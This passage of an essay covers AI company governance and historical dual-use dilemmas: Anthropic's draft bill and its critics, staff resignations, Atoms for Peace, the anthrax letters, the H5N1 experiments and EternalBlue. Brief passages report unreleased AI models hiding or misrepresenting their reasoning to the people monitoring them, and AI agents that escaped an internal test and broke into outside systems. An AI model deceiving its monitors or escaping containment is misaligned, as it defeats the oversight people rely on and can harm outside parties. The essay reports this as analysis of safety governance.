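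Critics also compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft weaker in two main ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding inspection. And the judge would have to consider how a stop order would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Hashim credited the draft with better rules on security, on models that escape and on AI that does AI research.

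Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered each criticism of the company's draft bill in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft put an earlier proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to leave states a bigger role, and pointed out that a court could halt a model the company was using only internally.

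The thresholds look odd after the summer's events. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so a court might well have found no grounds to stop the agents' developer. (The draft would at least have required a report, because the agents had broken into outside systems.)

Several critics thought they understood the motive. Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had good reason to fear an administration that had already punished it, but he would have let the states keep the power to stop a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also quotes Bullock's view that someone who took safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse.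 This argument is respectable, but a company would also find it very convenient, and Carlsmith, who had worried about this sort of pressure on his own judgement, would probably recognise the problem.

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei proposed much stronger measures. They would let the government block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum, states could go further, and companies that followed the rules could still face lawsuits, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He still opposed a full pause, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

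Public criticism may have caused the change, and so may private complaints from employees, whom both Wiblin and Mowshowitz had encouraged to speak up. A simpler explanation is that by the end of November Anthropic would have been defending a position it was likely to lose. The Democrats had won a majority in the House, and on 19 November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, released a summary of changes that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

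### Employees who spoke in public

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research, and for an international effort to give safety research time to catch up. The signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Two months later Amodei called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had other reasons for writing it, but at least the phrase in the title came from the employees' letter.

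Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned publicly in early September, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to develop the technology first because no rival would be as responsible. Zarkesh later made the same complaint about Anthropic.

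His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he promised not to explain why, and hardly anyone heard his reasons for decades.

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) considers this new, since earlier resignations hadn't brought such support from current employees.

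This counts against the fear that a salary and shares will keep people quiet, but it is weaker evidence that speaking out changes what a company does. Coxon's message "snowballed", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and some employees used the moment to urge executives to pause. Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay that Saturday. But the Hugging Face attack had frightened many of the same people in July, and Coxon said METR's report on it had shaken him too. His resignation may have brought forward an announcement that was coming anyway. OpenAI had also started training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

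By November the argument inside the companies had moved on to whether they should release their newest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that some unreleased models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Balesni had warned of something similar. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

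The companies disagreed with parts of this. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to a delay in training, which Amodei described more fully a few days later, and said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that last claim, because the agents responsible had escaped from an internal test.

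The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many colleagues share their views or how close the sources are to the decisions. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted Americans to hear from the employees directly. If Congress called them as witnesses, they could raise complaints with someone other than their managers and the press.

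### Arguments that outsiders never hear about

These episodes became public mostly because something had gone wrong. An employee who persuades a manager to cancel a dangerous experiment has no reason to resign or call a journalist, and the company may not want anyone to know it had planned the experiment.

The number of public quarrels at a company can be a misleading measure of how often its managers listen to staff. Suppose that staff at each of two companies raise 100 serious objections a year, and that managers accept 80 at the first company and 20 at the second. If one in 20 rejected objections reaches the newspapers, the public hears of one quarrel a year at the first company and four at the second, and may conclude that both ignore their staff. If fear of dismissal makes staff at the second company only a quarter as likely to talk to reporters, each company has one public quarrel a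 year, although the first accepts four times as many objections.

Companies sometimes describe these internal arguments themselves, though they choose which ones to disclose. Anthropic's staff got the time they asked for before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI admitted that in the spring of 2025 it had released a model update although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users, and later described the decision to release it as "the wrong call", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*.

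In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access as its own employees, except to a few subjects such as the design of its models. METR's staff could record how often safety staff object to something and what happens next, and publish the totals without revealing any secrets. Until somebody does this, the public record can show that particular safeguards failed, but not whether safety staff usually get their way.

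### How outside pressure can help insiders

Nearly all the visible successes depended on people outside the companies. Vox published the exit agreements, two attorneys general negotiated over OpenAI's structure, and critics attacked Anthropic's bill as soon as they could read it. Wiblin thinks such campaigns have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave.

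Radical critics may also help moderate ones by making them look sensible. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might instead discredit the whole movement, which Anton Leicht fears will happen in AI safety.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in all, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of a second group, including whether it had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. People who read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more, because they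 saw it as less radical by comparison and so identified with it more.

If executives react the same way, a safety researcher who asks for a six-week delay may seem more reasonable to them while protesters are blocking the entrance. But the experiments measured what members of the public said about groups they had just read about. Executives also have money at stake, and may respond to a threat by denying access to outsiders, including the evaluators whom safety staff want to let in.

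Radical aims didn't produce the effect without radical tactics. Senator Sanders's bill has a radical aim, a permanent ban on superintelligence, but he is pursuing it through the ordinary process in Congress. On these results, we shouldn't expect his bill to make moderate proposals more popular by comparison. It could still help insiders by making executives expect a strict law. An employee who wants a safeguard could then argue that the company will soon have to adopt it anyway, which is easier to tell a manager than that the company is wrong. Companies that oppose regulation were already becoming less confident before the election, when Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into political campaigns.

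## Whether spreading the civil use limits the weapon

A government that controls a technology other countries want can make safeguards a condition of sharing it, whereas safety staff at an AI company usually have little they can withhold to get a safeguard adopted. The United States began trying this with nuclear energy in 1953, offering other countries reactors, fuel and training if they promised not to use them for weapons. Researchers still disagree about whether the offer slowed the spread of nuclear weapons or sped it up.

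### The Atoms for Peace bargain

In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly that several nations knew how to make atomic weapons and that others, possibly all, would eventually learn. He proposed that the countries with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, give some of it to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and especially electricity generation in "the power-starved areas of the world".

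The Baruch Plan had failed seven years earlier partly because neither side would accept the other's terms for inspection. Eisenhower thought the great virtue of his proposal was that it could start without a complete system of inspection. The first contributions could be small. He hoped they would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, presumably because uranium in a power station can't also be in a bomb.

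The American arsenal instead grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The bank never held enough material to matter, and the United States and other suppliers mostly sold or gave reactors and fuel directly to individual countries.

The United Nations unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and the agency opened the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its statute gives it two duties that can conflict. It must spread the benefits of atomic energy throughout the world and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

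The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a formal exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries able to help them promised to do so. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

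Under the safeguards, a government reports how much nuclear material it has and where. The agency's inspectors check the figures, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They can't stop a government from taking material for a bomb, but they may discover it early enough for other countries to react. For many years they mainly checked the sites that governments had declared, which did little to reveal secret ones. A country can also leave the treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

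### How a power programme can help a weapons programme

Civil and military nuclear work overlap heavily, as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had warned. Reactors produce plutonium. A reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel, and a government can then put it into new fuel or a weapon. An enrichment plant concentrates the kind of uranium that splits most easily. The same machines can produce the fairly low concentration that power stations need and the very high concentration that bombs need.

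Article IV lets a country build any of these plants itself, rather than reserving them for an international owner, if it accepts inspection and keeps to peaceful uses. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) lists the usual reasons to worry about this. A power programme trains people and provides equipment that could be useful for weapons. It creates a nuclear establishment that may later lobby for a bomb to increase its budget and prestige. It also gives a government an innocent explanation for buying things that would otherwise look suspicious.

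The last worry led some critics to reject the bargain completely. Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (1980) argued that an effective policy against the spread of weapons was impossible while countries remained committed to nuclear power, but might become possible without it. If no country had a civil reason to buy a reprocessing plant, ordering one would be strong evidence that the buyer wanted weapons.

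### India's peaceful explosion

In India's case, much depended on the wording of the exchange. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as part of its aid. The United States sold the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised both countries to use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained the right to inspect the reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had not yet opened.

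CIRUS started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974, under the Rajasthan desert, it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promises. India hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test didn't violate it. Both suppliers had warned India that they wouldn't regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

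India's explanation was easier to defend because the United States had spent years looking for peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Project Plowshare, which the Atomic Energy Commission began in 1957, was supposed to dig harbours and canals and release natural gas from rock. In 1962 one of its tests blew a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert and spread fallout across several states. Three later explosions released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The programme ended in 1977 without producing a commercial use. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 nuclear explosions for civil purposes, some of which sealed burning gas wells.

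Plowshare went further than Atoms for Peace in trying to tame nuclear technology through civil use. Inspectors can tell a power reactor from a bomb, but a nuclear device used to dig a harbour is a bomb. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still included an article promising other countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions if these ever proved useful.

India would probably have built a bomb without Canada's reactor, since it had capable scientists and a strong motive after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It would have taken longer, and India would have had to do more of the work itself. Canada stopped its nuclear help after India's 1974 test, but by then India had the reactor, the plutonium plant and the people who could run them.

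The suppliers responded by tightening the terms for everyone else. Seven of them began meeting in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asked its members to require safeguards on their exports. In 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency decided to stop helping countries with enrichment and reprocessing. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted inspection at all their nuclear sites, including those they had built themselves, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Miller adds that in the 1970s American officials blocked or put tighter conditions on proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

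In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its rule. India agreed to put more of its civil reactors under inspection but kept its weapons. Countries that had given up the bomb in return for civil help could see that India now had both.

### What the statistics show

One case can't show whether civil help usually leads to weapons, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many cases. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) drew on more than 2,000 agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. It found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear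 assistance is proliferation-proof.

Four other scholars replied in the same journal the following year, in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance. It covers bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and enrichment and reprocessing plants. He too found that such help spreads weapons. But if the danger lies mainly in these few transfers, governments can ban them and still sell power stations.

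In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They counted the projects each country had under way from 1972 to 2000 and separated those on reactors or nuclear fuel from those in fields such as medicine and farming. The average country had 0.7 reactor or fuel projects in a given year. An increase to 4.1 raised the estimated probability that the country had a weapons programme from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase raised the estimated probability by 12 percentage points.

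These projects could be useful to a weapons programme even though they didn't include enrichment or reprocessing. A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the agency's aid had helped to develop. Another retired official remembered marking several proposed projects as risky. His colleagues were stunned, because nobody had done that before and they had no plan for what to do next.

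Miller looked at power stations instead, counting a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such a programme and never seriously pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had started building a power reactor first, and only Argentina had one running. Scholars doubt that it ever wanted a bomb.

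From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if there were no real difference. But richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and weapons programmes. After Miller adjusted for this, an energy programme raised the odds by an estimated 40%, though this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

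| Study | Civil help counted | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Agreements between countries | 1950–2000 | Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed |
| Brown and Kaplow | Agency projects on reactors and fuel | 1972–2000 | More projects went with a higher chance of having a weapons programme |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | 1954–2000 | No clear effect on the chance of starting one |

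All three studies depend on very few cases. Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in 47 years, so a judgement about one country can greatly affect the results. Iran began building a power station in 1975 but had suspended the work by the time it started its weapons programme, during its war with Iraq. Without Iran, the simplest version of Miller's test no longer comes close to showing a link between energy and weapons.

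### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. CIRUS was a research reactor, so Canada's help to India counts as nuclear assistance in Fuhrmann's data, but the reactor doesn't count as an energy programme in Miller's. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power station. Fuhrmann could therefore be right that nuclear help in general raises the risk, and Miller could be right that a working power industry doesn't.

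The studies also measure different outcomes. Brown and Kaplow's main test measures whether a country had a weapons programme in a given year, regardless of when it started. A government that already wants a bomb may ask for more help with uranium mining, which would produce a link between help and weapons programmes even if the help never led any government to want a bomb. When they looked only at new programmes, they still found more fuel projects beforehand, but the evidence was weaker when they looked three years back.

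Selection is harder to deal with, because suppliers don't choose their customers at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that concern about the spread of weapons did little to explain which countries received civil nuclear help. Suppliers used it to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries chosen for these reasons may well want a bomb whether or not they receive that help.

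An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries face a serious threat and each has a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme, while the other 80 each have a 1% chance. Civil help doesn't change these chances. If suppliers help 15 of the threatened countries and 25 of the safe ones, the average chance is about 4.4% among the countries that got help and 1.75% among the rest. Help then seems to make a weapons programme two and a half times as likely.

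Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that face similar threats, using records of military disputes and alliances. But those records may not capture how frightened a government was. Power stations could also look safer than they are if suppliers refuse to build them for the countries most likely to want weapons. Miller found little sign that this had happened often, though he couldn't rule it out.

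### Fuel supplies as leverage

Sanctions may explain why nuclear power programmes haven't led to more weapons. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks it also makes building one politically harder, because it attracts spies and gives the country something to lose from sanctions. If he is right, his data show no clear effect because two large effects roughly cancel out.

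In declassified intelligence reports, American analysts underestimated weapons programmes 51.5% of the time in countries without a nuclear energy programme and 14.8% of the time in countries with one. They weren't much more accurate overall about countries with energy programmes, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes far more often. A civil programme seems to have made analysts more suspicious, which also helps to deter cheating. Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme were under American sanctions in 29% of the years Miller examined, compared with 8.9% for those without one.

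Sweden started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its officials had worked out that ordinary power reactors fuelled by US enriched uranium would be cheaper than reactors better suited to making plutonium for weapons. The United States deliberately kept this fuel cheap and supplied it subject to inspections. Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb for several reasons, but by then a weapons programme would also have endangered its electricity supply.

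Taiwan had a weapons programme in the 1970s and expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them because the United States controlled its fuel. South Korea gave up its programme under similar pressure. Both governments also relied on the United States for military protection, which made the pressure more likely to work. Miller uses these cases to show that such pressure can work, rather than how often it does.

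South Africa was less vulnerable to this kind of pressure because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whether or not they gave up their nuclear weapons. It had used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant and then made bomb material there. Pakistan also used its energy programme to justify plants that later made bomb material. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities.

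Civil trade therefore limits weapons only if the supplier is willing to stop it and the buyer believes it will resume if the weapons work ends. A government that expects this pressure can also avoid civil trade and work in secret, as Israel and North Korea did. After Israel bombed an inspected Iraqi research reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology, and other countries learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. It wasn't unusual for inspected sites to become targets. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers many programmes that were officially peaceful and under the agency's safeguards.

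Even when the bargain holds, it can leave countries close to being able to build a bomb. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Miller thinks this is much better than 21 more nuclear powers, since a country without weapons can't start a nuclear war. But its neighbours have to guess what it will do next. For decades Iran defended its enrichment as a treaty right, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States used force to keep it from getting a bomb. The Belfer Center (2025) describes earlier efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as mostly successful, but says several trends are making a world with more nuclear powers possible again.

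One remedy is to share reactors but not fuel-making. The United States did this in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which gave up the right to make its own nuclear fuel, and later in an agreement with Taiwan. The publisher's introduction to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* criticizes American officials for seeming embarrassed by this success. Miller opposes demanding such a promise from every buyer, because buyers can go to Russia instead. American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017. A supplier that sets strict terms loses customers to one that doesn't, and loses its leverage over them.

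### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons stopped receiving regular pay. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research, foreign governments chose what to support, and the centre paid the scientists directly so that their institutes couldn't keep the money. Foreign partners also visited formerly secret laboratories, including some from the Soviet biological weapons programme.

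In a 2005 article, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether this kind of help worked. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

A scientist who tells an interviewer that he would consider a job in Pyongyang may never apply for one. The comparison also has a selection problem, because grants tend to go to better-known scientists with more foreign contacts, who might have stayed away from these countries anyway. Ball and Gerber adjusted for some differences between the scientists, but they couldn't assign grants at random.

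Redirecting weapons experts to civil work carries less risk than Atoms for Peace did, because they already know how to make weapons and no new experts need to be trained. The main danger is that the money keeps a weapons laboratory going. In 1999 US congressional auditors found that a similar Energy Department programme had paid some scientists who were still working on Russian weapons. In 2008 they reported that more than half the scientists in the projects they examined had never claimed any weapons experience.

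Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center and left in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan. By then Russia was again paying its weapons scientists regularly, so they had less reason to emigrate, but foreign governments lost one of their few ways of seeing what those scientists were doing.

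## Whether defensive work creates the danger it guards against

Defensive researchers often have to work with the dangerous thing itself, such as live anthrax, a software flaw that gives access to other people's computers, or an AI model that can break into a network, whereas a nuclear power station is at least one step away from a bomb. Someone may steal or leak the dangerous thing, and the people who handle it may have an accident or use it to attack others. Even if they are all careful and honest, what they learn may help attackers more than defenders.

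### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax to two American senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed for more than three years.

The notes in the 2001 anthrax letters threatened America and Israel, but investigators came to believe that the anthrax was American. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how genetic tests led the FBI to a single flask at the army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had made the spores in the flask and looked after them. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night before both mailings and couldn't give investigators a good reason.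 They thought he wanted to save his vaccine programme, which was failing before the attacks and revived after them. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The government closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

No court ever tested this conclusion. The FBI had also investigated Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute, before clearing him. A National Academies committee of scientists found that the genetic evidence fitted the FBI's account but didn't prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). In 2007, an FBI team had recommended experiments to check this, but the bureau never did them, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. The committee took no position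 on whether Ivins was guilty.

His guilt matters less than it might seem for judging defensive research. The committee agreed with the FBI that the letters contained a strain called Ames. Scientists had isolated it in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the army's institute, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Whoever posted the letters therefore probably used anthrax descended from a stock that scientists kept for research. (Samples from one overseas site gave inconsistent signs of the strain, and the committee wanted someone to look into them further.)

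The government responded by building more laboratories. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of American laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens had grown from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still at the planning stage. Two years later GAO found that the expansion had begun without a coordinated strategy, and that each agency had decided for itself how much space it needed. The country needed better treatments for anthrax, but if the FBI was right that Ivins, a biodefence scientist, carried out the attacks, the expansion gave many more scientists access similar to his.

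### Making bird flu spread between mammals

By late 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Flu spreads among ferrets much as it does among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

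An American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would help others repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, approving Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

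Anthony Fauci, whose federal institute had helped pay for the research, wrote that year that "the benefits of such experiments and the resulting knowledge outweigh the risks". He thought a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists had to stay ahead of that threat. Supporters hoped for early warning and earlier vaccines, as the scientists at Ana's laboratory do. Some virologists had also doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, and governments that believed them might have stopped preparing for it.

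Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this kind of work, answers in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had properly compared the risks with the benefits before the flu experiments. He points out that his field has never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one after the experiments came from a coronavirus. That wrong guess limits what supporters can claim for the flu research, though it doesn't make the research useless. A laboratory that wants to prepare a defence this way has to choose the right virus, and then the right changes to it, from an enormous number of possibilities.

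The two sides also disagreed widely about the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to the outside world less than once in 33 billion years.

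Lipsitch and Inglesby started from records of accidents at many laboratories, whereas Fouchier started from an assumed infection rate and multiplied it by the protection he expected from each of his safeguards, such as sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff. His method works only if the safeguards fail independently. A worker who breaks the rules or doesn't realise they are infected may defeat several at once, and someone who means to do harm certainly can. I trust the accident records more, although few of them involve laboratories as well protected as Fouchier's.

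### American policy on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, and governments have struggled to define the dangerous part.

In 2014 several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, made the risk harder to dismiss. That October the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make flu and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or easier to catch. It allowed funding again in December 2017, subject to a special review of each project. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed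 the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement finally came on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

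- It aims at one of seven outcomes, achieves one, or runs a substantial risk of doing so. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it to spread, and bringing back an extinct one. Creating mirror organisms also counts.
- It could seriously damage public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

Projects that only might meet this definition need approval from an independent review body. A researcher who gets a forbidden result by accident has to stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for biology for up to five years.

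Wain-Hobson reads this as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). It would probably also cover the work at Ana's laboratory, but only if the federal government funded that work. If the laboratory paid for the virus experiments privately and took federal grants for other biology, it would only have to report the experiments once a year. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out in November. The policy also generally allows scientists to design dangerous organisms on a computer, provided they don't make them and no country or institution on a government list of concern is involved.

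ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said the banned categories were so broad that they would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead invest in safer buildings and better training. Officials reply, in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that scientists may still develop medical defences against bioterrorism. Under the policy, reviewers should weigh the benefit of such defences against the possible harm, so their decisions will depend a good deal on who they are.

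Segal may get part of what he wants. In August the National Institutes of Health proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

The new policy's timetable is confusing because one part gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which would have been mid-November, and another gives them 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. Work already stopped under Trump's order stays stopped in the meantime. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* tells the university's scientists that this will last until the National Institutes of Health sets its own requirements.

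### The flaw behind WannaCry

The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect American ones, once found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency built a tool to exploit the flaw and used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Former employees later told the Washington Post that the tool had produced extraordinary intelligence.

The US National Security Agency learned that EternalBlue, its tool for breaking into Windows computers, had been stolen and warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded money. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to switch it off. The American and British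 governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

The National Audit Office, in *Investigation: WannaCry Cyber Attack and the NHS* (2017), found that WannaCry had disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts and estimated that the trusts had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same stolen tool along with other methods. The White House blamed the Russian military and estimated the damage at $10 billion.

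Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so organisations that hadn't installed it share the blame. But if the agency had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer vulnerable computers would have been left by 2017. Nobody outside the government can say whether the intelligence the agency gained was worth the harm the leak did to hospitals and companies that had never heard of the flaw.

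### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

The agency's decision would be easier to defend if other people rarely found the same flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 undisclosed flaws, and the tools for exploiting them, that a private research group had collected. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection.

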